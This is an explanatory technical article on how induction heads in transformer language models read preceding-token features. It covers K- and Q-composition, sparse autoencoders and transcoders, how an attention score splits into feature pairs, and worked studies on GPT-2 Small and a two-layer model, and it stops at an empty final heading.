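# Preceding-token features and how induction heads read them

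## How induction works in heads, and what a description in features must show

In research on language models, induction means completing a repeated pattern. After text of the form [A][B] … [A], a model performing induction predicts [B]. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appears early in a passage, the model will often complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". Models do this even on strings of random words, where statistics about English don't help, so a stored list of likely word pairs cannot fully explain induction.

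In the usual account, induction uses two attention heads. An early head marks each position with the word just before it. A later head compares the current word with those marks to find where the pattern last occurred, then copies the word there. Preceding-token features have been proposed as these marks. They are directions in the model's internal activity, found by training a second network on that activity, and each is active at a position because of the word before it. For example, one feature might mean "the previous token was Aunt".

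### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

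Two kinds of layer read from the stream and write to it. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. If information about one word appears at the position of the next word, an attention head must have moved it there.

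A head computes three short vectors at every position, often of 64 or 128 numbers each, from the residual stream $x$ at that position: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. To settle how strongly one position attends to another, the head takes the dot product of the query at the attending position and the key at the other:

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ is the stream at the attending position and $x_k$ is the stream at the position it is compared with, which is never later in these models. The softmax function turns the scores into weights by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The weights are therefore positive and add up to one, and a score a few points above the others gets nearly all the weight. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$,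 and adds the result to the stream at the attending position.

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two jobs that can be studied separately. The query-key circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, sets where the head attends. The output-value circuit, $W_O W_V$, sets what it copies from there. An induction head uses different information for each job.

### Two heads on five tokens

In the sequence "coat lamp river stone lamp", "lamp" is [A] and "river" is [B], so induction predicts "river" next.

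The previous-token head acts first, in an early layer. At position 3, its query matches the key at position 2. Its output-value circuit extracts the identity of the token there and adds a vector to the stream at position 3 meaning "the token before this one is lamp". The stream at position 3 now encodes both the current token, "river", and the previous one, "lamp", in different directions. The head does the same along the whole sequence.

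| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Match with the query "lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coat | none | no |
| 2 | lamp | after coat | no |
| 3 | river | after lamp | yes |
| 4 | stone | after river | no |
| 5 | lamp | after stone | no |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5, its query matrix reads the current token, "lamp". Its key matrix reads mostly the mark at each position, not the token there. The score is therefore high at position 3, where the mark is "after lamp", and low elsewhere, including at position 2, where the token is "lamp" but the mark is "after coat". Softmax gives position 3 most of the weight. The output-value circuit then reads the token at position 3, "river", rather than the mark, and writes to position 5 a vector that raises the probability of "river" as the next token.

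Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through its keys. In a model with attention layers only, one can write down the relevant part of the score. If $t$ is the embedding of "lamp" and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ the output-value circuit of the previous-token head, the score at position 3 contains the term

$$t^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, t$$

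scaled by how strongly the previous-token head attended to position 2. The same embedding appears at both ends. For the circuit to work on any word, the product of matrices in the middle has to give a high value whenever the two ends agree.

Elhage and colleagues checked this on a two-layer model without MLP layers. They ran it on a random string of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. They also examined the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should mostly have positive eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches vectors that stay on the same line), and the induction heads scored near the positive extreme on both the matching term and the output-value circuit. This is good evidence but not proof, as they concede, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens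 it is supposed to copy. They later corrected a diagram in which a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The correction showed that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even in a toy model the mark can cover more than the token just before.

A single attention layer cannot perform induction in the ordinary architecture. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that the right score at position 3 depends on the token at position 2, but a first-layer head computes that score from positions 3 and 5 alone. The researchers tested this by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous position's key, with a learned weight. One-layer models with this change became markedly better at predicting later tokens from earlier ones, an improvement that unaltered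 one-layer models never show. This is fairly direct evidence that a single layer lacks information about the preceding token in the key.

In the same study, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the improvement with longer context. They did not remove heads from their large models, and they say they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. For those models, they define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the probability of the token it attends to. This definition covers only the head's behaviour, so a head can meet it whatever its keys contain.

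GPT-2 Small, a model of about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has several such heads. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, ran the model on a random sequence repeated once and followed a head in layer 5. During the first pass, when there was nothing yet to match, the head attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. During the second, its attention shifted to the token that had followed the current one in the first pass. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to one even when no position matches, so the head needs a default position, and the starting token serves as one.

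### The route through the query

Q-composition is another circuit that produces the same behaviour. The earlier head changes the later head's queries and leaves its keys unchanged. In the five-token example, an early head at position 5 attends to position 2, which holds the same token, and copies that position's number to position 5. The induction head reads this number, shifts it forward by one to form its query, and matches the query against keys that carry each position's own number. It therefore attends to position 3 and copies "river" as before.

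Nothing in this version encodes "after lamp". The stream at position 3 needs only its own position and token, and the match is between two positions. A model can use this route only if the residual stream contains positional information that a head can move. GPT-2 adds this information at the start, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of the mechanism there. The models they trained themselves do not add it to the stream. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough on an online forum, adds that heads of this sort seem to form less easily because they require arithmetic on positions. Still, an induction head in GPT-2 Small could in principle use either route or some of both. Its attention pattern alone does not show which, so describing what the keys and queries contain would add to the head-level account here.

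### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The stream at position 3 is hard to interpret because it is a vector of several hundred numbers or more, to which every earlier component has added. The individual numbers mean little, and even single neurons in the MLP layers tend to respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the common explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of neurons. If only a few features are active at once, a suitable second network might recover them.

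A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is such a network. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a much longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, from which it rebuilds $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, the same for every text, and $f_i$ says how strongly that direction is present at one position. The vector $b$ is a constant bias. Training minimises

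$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term penalizes poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Shu and colleagues note that without the right-hand term, the network could reproduce its input without separating it into features. Many variants have followed, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a loss with these two terms.

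The objective has no term for meaning, so researchers label each feature afterwards, for example as "after lamp", by reading the texts on which it is most active. These labels can be wrong or too narrow. The penalty also makes feature activations systematically too small, a known side effect that Shu and colleagues call shrinkage. Attention scores multiply one activation by another, which compounds the error. If both activations are ten per cent too low, their product is 19 per cent too low, and other terms in the sum have to make up the difference.

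A transcoder has the same form and a different target. Where an SAE rebuilds its own input, a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it on

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and the $z_i$ are its feature activations. The gain is in tracing causes. An MLP layer sends everything through a dense tangle of neurons, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes with the text. Between two transcoder features at the same position, the direct effect is the earlier feature's activation times a number that depends only on the weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes per-layer transcoders, which imitate one MLP layer, from cross-layer ones,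 which learn jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLP layers as well.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared transcoders and SAEs in a blind test, using 50 random features of each from one layer of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. Six transcoder features and 16 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. Features that do this are current-token features. They represent which token is at the current position, and induction needs them on the query side.

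Transcoders do not move information between positions, so a head still has to carry "lamp" from position 2 to position 3, and "river" from position 3 to position 5. An attribution graph is a diagram for one text that shows how much each active feature contributed to others. If researchers hold the attention weights fixed when they draw it, the graph will show that "river" reached the last position but not why the head attended to "river". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in an earlier graph for "Aunt Sally" in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

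### The attention score as a sum over pairs of features

To fill the gap they use the fact that the score is bilinear: with the weights fixed, it is linear in the stream at the query position and linear in the stream at the key position. Write each stream as features plus bias plus error, where the error $e$ is whatever the features fail to rebuild:

$$x_q = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j f_j\, d_j + b + e_k$$

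The index $i$ runs over features at the query position and $j$ over features at the key position. Put both sums into the formula for the score and multiply out:

$$x_q^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, f_j \left( d_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_j \right) + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}$$

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features. The number in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, so it measures how well this head matches feature $i$ with feature $j$ on any text. The activations $f_i$ and $f_j$ measure how much of each feature is present in the current text. For the five tokens, K-composition predicts a large term at position 3 for the pair "current token is lamp" and "after lamp".

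The query and key sides each have three parts (features, bias and error), so multiplying them gives nine groups of terms. One group is the feature pairs. Three more involve the bias but no error. Two of these, the query features with the key-side bias and the bias with itself, add the same amount at every key position, so they cancel in the softmax. The third, the query-side bias with the key features, raises the score of positions with certain features whatever the current token is. The other five groups contain an error on at least one side. Because the error absorbs whatever is left, the equation holds exactly however bad the autoencoder is, so it is not evidence that the features explain anything. That depends on how much of the score the feature pairs account for.

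Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used the same expansion a year earlier to follow a repeated "WebM" through GPT-2 Small. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every component that writes to the stream and added the results together, with the positional embedding as a separate term. Their formula for the score keeps only the feature pairs and leaves out position and error. This is convenient, but in GPT-2 it would omit at least part of a match by Q-composition, which pairs information about position in the query with information about position in the key.

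Standard attention divides the dot product by the square root of the head dimension before the softmax, a factor that Elhage and colleagues leave out of their notation. This factor is constant (8 for a head of 64 dimensions) and divides every term equally, so it doesn't change how the pairs rank, but it does affect how sharp the softmax is.

Normalisation is harder to handle, because most transformers rescale the stream each time a layer reads it. They subtract the mean, divide by the spread of the numbers and apply learned weights. Elhage and colleagues show that every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be folded into $W_Q$, $W_K$ and the bias. The divisor differs at each position and depends on the whole stream. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalisation with a linear approximation for the particular text and pass the feature directions through it first, so that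 the decomposition holds for that text. Deleting a feature afterwards also changes the divisor slightly, which the fixed sum does not include.

Many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the query and key matrices vary with position. The score then depends partly on position in a way that no feature in the stream represents. This may be minor for the induction head's match, but it matters more for the previous-token head, which has to attend one step back.

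### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and they already include normalisation and the division by the square root of the head dimension. Suppose that only "river" at position 3 and "stone" at position 4 compete for the induction head's attention from the second "lamp". At position 5 the current-token feature for "lamp" has an activation of 4. At position 3 the preceding-token feature "after lamp" has an activation of 3. The head's weights match the two directions with a strength of 0.8. This pair contributes

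$$4 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 9.6$$

All other terms at position 3 add 0.5, for a score of 10.1. The score at position 4 is 1.2. The attention to "river" is then

$$\frac{e^{10.1}}{e^{10.1} + e^{1.2}} \approx 0.9999$$

If we now set the preceding-token feature to zero and change nothing else, the score at position 3 drops to 0.5, below the rival score of 1.2, and the attention to "river" falls to $e^{0.5} / (e^{0.5} + e^{1.2})$, or about 0.33. It doesn't fall to zero because softmax weights are always positive. They also sum to 1, so the attention that "river" loses moves to other tokens. In a real text, most of it might go to the first token.

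Halving the feature's activation to 1.5 has much less effect. The pair then contributes 4.8, the score is 5.3, and "river" still gets about 98 per cent of the attention. A preceding-token feature that captures only half of the true signal could therefore look sufficient in an experiment that measures where the head attends.

Methods that measure importance by small changes have the opposite problem. At a weight of 0.9999 the softmax is nearly flat, so a small change in the score changes the attention by only about 0.00014 per point. Elhage and colleagues warned, before anyone had features to test, that when an induction head attends confidently, a gradient assigns little importance to the token responsible. Working with the score before the softmax avoids this problem and makes the 9.6 easy to see.

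Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the score has a limitation too, because the attention a position gets also depends on the scores of other positions. If "stone" had also scored 10.1 for some unrelated reason, the pair at "river" would still contribute 9.6, but "river" would get half the attention. A large term explains why the head attended to a position only if the other positions have nothing equal to it.

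### Four links

Describing the two-head circuit in terms of features involves four claims, and an account of induction by K-composition needs separate evidence for each.

1. **A preceding-token feature is active at the position after the first [A].** In the example this is "after lamp" at "river". The feature should stay active when another word replaces "river" and fall silent when another word replaces "lamp". Otherwise it may be a feature for the pair "lamp river", or for "river" alone.

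2. **A previous-token head wrote it.** The contribution has to arrive through the output-value circuit of a head that attends one step back. An MLP layer may sharpen or relabel the signal on the way, which the two-layer models without MLP layers could never reveal.

3. **The induction head's key reads it, paired with a current-token feature in the query.** The pair should supply a large part of the score at this position and much less at the rivals. Better still is an experiment that removes the feature from the key alone and finds that the attention moves away.

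4. **The output-value circuit copies [B].** Once the head attends to "river", the current-token feature for "river" has to pass through $W_O W_V$ and raise the probability of "river" at the end of the text. This can hold while the reason for the attention stays unknown, as in an attribution graph with fixed attention weights.

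## Attention-output autoencoders on a two-layer model and GPT-2 Small

Copying is the easiest of the four links to find in features, because the copied token has to appear in the induction head's output. In the early paper *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the outputs of the second attention layer of a two-layer model and of all twelve attention layers of GPT-2 Small. They found good evidence for copying and some for preceding-token features, but mostly did not examine the match between query and key.

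### One autoencoder for all the heads in a layer

Kissane and colleagues take each head's weighted average of values, before $W_O$ multiplies it, and concatenate the averages from all the heads in a layer. In GPT-2 Small this gives a vector $z$ of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, which the autoencoder rebuilds as a sum of features.

Since $W_O$ is a fixed linear map, they expected to find the same features on either side of it. Working before $W_O$ keeps the heads' outputs separate, because the first 64 numbers in a feature's direction $d_i$ belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on. (Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 4.11 is the twelfth head in the fifth layer.) Training a separate autoencoder for each head would also keep them separate, but it would split any feature that several heads produce together.

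To estimate which heads write a feature, the researchers compare the lengths of these slices. The share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The shares add up to 1, so twelve equal heads would have 0.083 each. They take little compute because they need only the autoencoder's decoder weights. They are also rough, because they are the same for every text and don't reflect whether $W_O$ stretches one head's slice more than another's.

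For a particular text they use what they call direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, and leaving out the bias, a feature's activation is the dot product of $z$ with the feature's encoder weights $w_i$. This is a sum over heads. Each head's part of $z$ is a weighted sum of values, so the activation is also a sum over the positions those values came from:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}} = \sum_k w_{i,k}^{\top} z_k = \sum_k \sum_s a_{k,s}\; w_{i,k}^{\top} v_{k,s}$$

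Here $a_{k,s}$ is head $k$'s attention weight on position $s$, and $v_{k,s}$ is its value there. In the earlier example, "coat lamp river stone lamp", a feature meaning "river is next" might have an activation of 6 at the second "lamp". If the term for the induction head and position 3 is 5.7, that head copied nearly all of the feature from "river". The sum doesn't show why the head attended to position 3, because the attention weights are inputs to it.

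The researchers then apply the same idea repeatedly to trace a feature back through several layers. They freeze the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation.

1. They pick an active attention-output feature and find the earlier position that contributed most to it.
2. They break the residual stream at that position into features, using a second set of autoencoders that Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2 Small's stream, and compute what each of these features contributed through the heads' value matrices.
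3. They split a contributing feature among the components that wrote it: the token embedding, the positional embedding, and the earlier attention and MLP layers.
4. They split the output of an earlier attention layer into its own attention-output features, choose one, and start again from there.

The trace stops at any MLP layer, because the layer's contribution is not linear in its input. Induction poses a more basic problem, because every step of the trace goes through values, while under K-composition the mark "after lamp" enters the induction head through its key. A trace that starts from "river is next" leads to position 3 and then to whatever made the value there look like "river". It cannot follow the key to "after lamp" and from there to the first "lamp".

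### The "board" feature

The main example comes from GELU-2L, a two-layer model with MLP layers that Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, had built for interpretability research. The autoencoder for its second attention layer has 16,384 features, about 12 of which are active at a typical position. Replacing the layer's real output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 87 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides over an output of all zeros. The researchers note that some would consider zeros too harsh a baseline, and a harsher baseline makes this percentage higher.

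One feature in this dictionary, which the researchers label "'board' is next by induction", is active on the second "black" in a text like "blackboard: shared black". On a random sequence of repeated tokens, it was active only where "board" should come next, whereas a general induction feature would be active wherever any pattern repeats. The researchers also tested a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a chalkboard, cut off after "chalk". The feature was inactive there, although the model confidently predicts "board", so it doesn't simply mean that "board" is likely. It became active when they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

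They also compared the feature with a simple rule that flags every repeat of a token that preceded "board" earlier in the text. The feature's strong activations almost always fell on flagged places, but weak ones often did not, partly because the rule misses loose repetitions. In a million tokens, the rule flagged 68 places where the feature was inactive. The researchers read all 68 and judged that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in each, often because another token was more likely to come next. In one case, a passage of program code, the repeated token precedes a different word on almost every line. The number 68 is hard to interpret alone because repeats of "board" are rare in ordinary text. The researchers' reading of the cases is more useful, although they knew what they hoped to find.

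Head 1.6, an induction head by the usual behavioural test, accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in the feature's activation over 10 million tokens. Most of the contribution to the feature came from positions holding "board", and for activations above 5 the proportion was over 99.9 per cent. Downstream, the feature's direction raises the model's prediction of "board" more than that of any other token. When the researchers removed the feature wherever it was active, 82 per cent of the total increase in loss occurred where "board" was the correct next token.

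These results are strong evidence for the link from [B] to the prediction. They include a causal test on the output side, and on the input side, attribution by source position traces the source to the position of "board". The attribution doesn't identify a specific current-token feature there, though it would be surprising if something other than such a feature were responsible.

In preliminary work on the same feature, the group tested where the match comes from. They took a text in which "motherboard" appears and "mother" comes up again, and changed the first "mother" to "chalk", which removes the repetition. They then swapped the outputs of individual first-layer heads between the two versions, at the position of the first "board", and measured the "board" feature. The output of head 0.2, a previous-token head, was necessary, as K-composition predicts. This connects heads 0.2 and 1.6 causally,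 but the swap replaces everything head 0.2 wrote at that position, so it doesn't show which directions in that output mattered or whether they reached head 1.6 through its key.

### A feature for every copied token

"Board" is one of hundreds of such features. To find the others, Kissane and colleagues selected the features in the same dictionary for which head 1.6 had a share of at least 0.6. There were 586, about 5 per cent of the features that are ever active. To test each feature's behaviour, the researchers found the token it raises most, took 200 random texts containing that token, and checked that the feature was inactive just before the token when the pair of tokens first appeared and active there when the pair appeared again. A feature passed if it behaved as expected more than 60 per cent of the time.

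Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with 3 of the 500 control features, for which head 1.6 had a share below 0.1. This contrast clearly shows that the family is real, though the researchers call their method crude and expect many false positives and false negatives. In preliminary work, they replaced head 1.6's output with its average, and 443 of the 450 features stopped activating.

The autoencoder describes induction with separate features for individual tokens, such as "board" and "dash", whereas at the level of heads induction looks like a single operation that copies whatever token it finds. Dividing attention into sparse units splits copying up in a similar way. Covering the model's whole vocabulary would take about 50,000 features, one for each token, which is three times the size of the entire dictionary. Kissane and colleagues suggest that tokens without their own feature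 may appear as combinations of other features, which would account for some of the weak, off-topic activations.

If a previous-token head can mark any word, a full set of preceding-token features also needs one feature per token. The GPT-2 Small autoencoders have 24,576 features, or 49,152 in layers 5 and 7, while the model's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. They can have separate features for common preceding words, but the information about many rare ones must end up in mixtures of features or in the error term. Since induction also works on random rare tokens, an explanation based on these features will be incomplete on the random-token texts that define the behaviour.

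### What previous-token heads write

Kissane and colleagues tried to find a role for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. For every head, they took the ten features in which it had the largest share, read texts on which these were active, and looked for a common theme. They labelled head 4.11 a previous-token head because all ten features fit that description. The label agrees with what others had seen in the attention weights. A diagram in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) shows layer 4, head 11 of GPT-2 focusing on the previous token. The person who read the features mostly did not know which heads earlier studies had described, so this agreement is some evidence for the label.

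The label for head 4.11 would be stronger evidence if the paper's appendix included examples of the features, which the group displayed only online. The label alone doesn't show whether each feature means "after X" for a particular word X, as K-composition requires, or something vaguer, such as "second half of a common phrase". The sample is also small and selective, since it contains only the features that head 4.11 dominates. The researchers warn that a head with several functions can appear to have only one when they examine just ten features.

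The paper has one clear preceding-token feature, in layer 2, labelled "I follow Dave". Its strongest examples are on the first pieces of the surnames in "Dave Schreiber", "Dave Grohl" and "Dave Chappelle", and in each case the source position is "Dave". The researchers found it while tracing a different text, where it was active on "is" after "Dave". In at least these four cases, the feature stays active when the current token changes, as the first link requires.

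By decoder weights, no head in layer 2 has a share of this feature above 0.18, and four heads have more than 0.10. If these shares are roughly right, several heads write the feature together. The two-head account could still hold, because the induction head reads the sum of what earlier heads wrote. But removing one previous-token head could leave much of the feature in place.

In the text where the researchers found it, this feature also had nothing to do with induction. They gave the model "So Dave is a really good friend isn't" and started from a late feature that promotes "he" and "his". The largest contribution came from the position of "is". There they traced one residual-stream feature back to several earlier components, including the attention layer in which "I follow Dave" was active. So GPT-2 Small seems to store the name at the position after it and retrieve it from there, through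 attention values, when predicting a pronoun. This evidence is weak because the error term at "is" contributed more than any single feature, and the largest contribution to the feature they traced came from an MLP layer, where the method has to stop. Even so, a model may have many uses for knowing the previous token, so finding preceding-token features does not establish that induction heads read them.

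### Long-prefix and short-prefix induction heads

Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, which look redundant. Kissane and colleagues read the top ten features for each and found that those for head 5.1 tended to be active where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "A B C … A B", where C should come next. For head 5.5, a single matching token was usually enough.

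A test without the autoencoder compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 by induction score, which is a head's average attention to the token that should come next by induction. On random tokens, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with two or more. Head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one.

Next they took natural texts with a long match and replaced A with a random token, so that only B still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. In a random sample of ordinary text, head 5.1 was also mostly continuing a long match when it attended strongly. The hypothesis came from the features, but attention patterns confirmed it, so the confirmation doesn't depend on how good the features are.

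Head 5.1 must therefore use more information than the simple two-head circuit provides. In that circuit, the query contains "current token is B" and the key at C contains "after B". Replacing A changes neither, so the score at C should stay the same. The query of head 5.1 must also depend on the token before the current one, and the match must also depend on the token two places before C.

There are several ways to build this. The key at C could have a second mark, "two after A", which pairs with a preceding-token feature "after A" in the query. The two matches would simply add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each match adds 5 points to the score at C, and that the token at the start of the text, where the head attends by default, has a score of 8. With one match, C gets

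$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + e^{8}} \approx 0.05$$

of the attention, and with two matches

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{8}} \approx 0.88$$

The softmax can turn a plain sum into something close to an all-or-nothing rule, so the sharp drop in the experiment doesn't prove that the model has a special feature for the pair. The model might still have one, since an MLP layer could combine the two tokens into a single feature "after A B". Or the head could use Q-composition, in which case the keys need only their own positions and the query has to combine information from earlier heads about both A and B. An MLP layer isn't essential, at least in a small model. Kissane and colleagues note that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier found long-prefix induction in both of the induction heads they studied in a two-layer attention-only model.

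Kissane and colleagues do not identify which of these head 5.1 uses. Their features could not have shown this, because they represent what the head outputs after it has attended. The result still adds to the head-level account by showing that "induction head" covers at least two matching rules in one layer, and that a single preceding-token feature in the key is enough for only one of them.

### A query-key circuit for names

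The researchers list the query-key circuits that set attention patterns as unexplained, although they decompose one in an appendix, for a head that copies names. The model reads a text that mentions "John and Mary" and then describes John giving something to someone, and it has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had found that induction heads detect the repeated "John" and pass on a signal about position, which later heads use to attend to "Mary", but nobody knew what the signal was.

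In the attention output of layer 5, Kissane and colleagues found three features whose removal affected the model's predictions. All three are active on a repeated name, and they differ in whether the name's first mention came before or after the word "and". An experiment without the autoencoder supports this interpretation. The researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with those from a very different text. That text had other names and extra filler, and kept only the name's position relative to "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its preference for the right name, relative to a baseline in which those outputs were set to zero. It retained 43 per cent when the replacement text differed from the original only in using "alongside" instead of "and".

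Ordinary induction doesn't fully explain this result for the name that came after "and". An induction head copies what came *after* the first mention, but here the second mention also has information about what came *before* the first. Some head must have moved that information, either directly from "and" or from the name's first mention, if that position already encoded the preceding token.

The researchers then expanded part of the attention score of head 9.9, a name-copying head, into pairs of features. On the query side they used layer 5's attention-output features, as passed on by head 8.6, and on the key side they used features of the residual stream at the second name. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs accounted for 62 per cent of the variance in this part of the score. The terms with an error on either side together accounted for about 15 per cent. Only two features were needed on the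 key side, and both appear to be active on names that follow "and".

An attention head can thus read, through its key, a feature that depends on the preceding token. This makes the corresponding claim about induction heads more plausible, but induction is harder. In these prompts the preceding token is always "and", so the head only has to recognise one fixed word, whereas an induction head has to compare the preceding token with the current one, whatever the two are. Kissane and colleagues did not carry out the expansion for head 5.1, 5.5 or any other induction head. Ge and colleagues did so in the same year, for the repeated "WebM".

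## The "WebM" example in GPT-2 Small

Ge and colleagues followed one repeated word through GPT-2 Small and named features for all four links of the induction circuit. Their prompt is "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." "WebM" is two tokens, "Web" and "M", so induction predicts "M" after the second "Web". The trace goes further than those of Kissane and colleagues because it covers the induction head's query and key as well as its values. Ge and colleagues presented the work at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, and gave this example only a few short paragraphs.

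### A graph with fixed attention

Ge's group rebuilt the residual stream with SAEs for the word embeddings and the outputs of the twelve attention layers, and transcoders for the twelve MLP layers. Each dictionary started with 24,576 features. Each feature's name shows which component it belongs to. L0M.88 is feature 88 of the transcoder for MLP layer 0, and L2A.14876 is a feature in the output of attention layer 2.

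In the first pass, the researchers run the model on the prompt and hold the attention weights at the values they take there. An earlier feature $j$ at position $s$ then adds

$$a_{h,s}\, f_j \left( w_u^{\top}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, d_j \right)$$

to an attention-output feature $u$ through head $h$. Here $a_{h,s}$ is the head's attention weight on position $s$, and $w_u$ is the encoder direction of feature $u$. The number in brackets is the same for every text. Transcoder features have similar fixed connections to the features before them, so the model becomes a network of sums and constant multiples, with a ReLU inside each feature. Ge and colleagues call this a linear computation graph and stress that it needs no linear approximation of the MLP layers. That is true once the transcoders are in place, but a transcoder is itself an approximation. The one for MLP layer 0 explains 94 per cent of the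 variance in that layer's output, and the one for layer 4 explains 73 per cent.

The researchers concede in an appendix that such contributions are trivial unless one also explains what was held constant. The second pass provides that explanation for attention. They take a head that mattered in the first pass, break down its attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and trace the features in the largest pairs back through the graph. If another head wrote one of those features, they can break down that head's score the same way.

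Hierarchical attribution was developed for graphs too large to inspect by hand. It scores each feature by its activation times its gradient, the rate at which the chosen output changes with that activation. It works backwards from the output and discards low-scoring features as it reaches them, so influence passing through a discarded feature no longer counts. On 20 prompts from the "John and Mary" name task, this recovered more of the model's output than discarding the same number of features at the end.

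### Copying the "M"

The trace involves three positions:

| Position | Features | Use |
|---|---|---|
| first "Web" | identity of the token | source of the mark that head 2.2 writes |
| first "M" | "this token is M": L0M.88 and others | read by head 5.1 through its values |
| first "M" | "the previous token is Web": L2A.14876, L2A.17608 | read by head 5.1 through its key |
| second "Web" | "this token is Web": L0M.1270, L1M.23399 | read by head 5.1 through its query |

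The researchers start with a feature at the second "Web", in the output of attention layer 5, that makes the model more likely to predict a single capital letter. The feature L0M.88, active at the first "M", supplies 35.0 per cent of its activation. Seven more features at the same position, from attention layer 0 and MLP layers 1 and 3, supply another 33.0 per cent. Each of the seven represents either the token "M" or single capital letters in general. Most of these contributions pass through head 5.1.

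The remaining 32 per cent is the net contribution of smaller features and errors, which could include large positive and negative amounts. Because contributions can be negative, the positive ones can add up to more than 100 per cent. In another of the paper's examples, about text inside square brackets, a single feature supplies 314.2 per cent of a later feature's activation at one position, and other features cancel most of it.

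The starting feature is also less specific than the "board" feature in the two-layer model. It makes single capital letters more likely as a group, so it helps explain why the model predicts "M" rather than "site", but it doesn't fully explain why the model predicts "M" rather than "G". Other features in layer 5 or later presumably determine the letter. The trace does show head 5.1 reading "M" features at the correct position, which is the input half of the copying link.

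### "Web" meets "preceded by Web"

Ge and colleagues expanded head 5.1's high attention score on the first "M" and found that the top contributors paired a "Web" feature in the query with a "preceded by Web" feature in the key. The query features are L0M.1270 and L1M.23399, and the key features are L2A.14876 and L2A.17608. K-composition predicts this pairing, and here it appears in an actual induction head. The name-copying head that Kissane's group decomposed did not require this comparison.

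The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the score the named pairs supply, but the paper's text ranks them without giving their share. The paper's averages for layers 0 to 4 add up to about 560 active features at each position, not counting the embeddings, so one query position and one key position have roughly 300,000 possible feature pairs between them. It would be a striking simplification if four features supplied most of the score, but they could also be the largest terms while supplying only a tenth of it.

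The researchers also leave the softmax out of the explanation because they consider it simple enough, and they do not report the same expansion at a competing position. The trace therefore shows what raised the score at "M" but not whether these pairs are why the head attended to "M" over other positions.

### Token identity after the MLP layers

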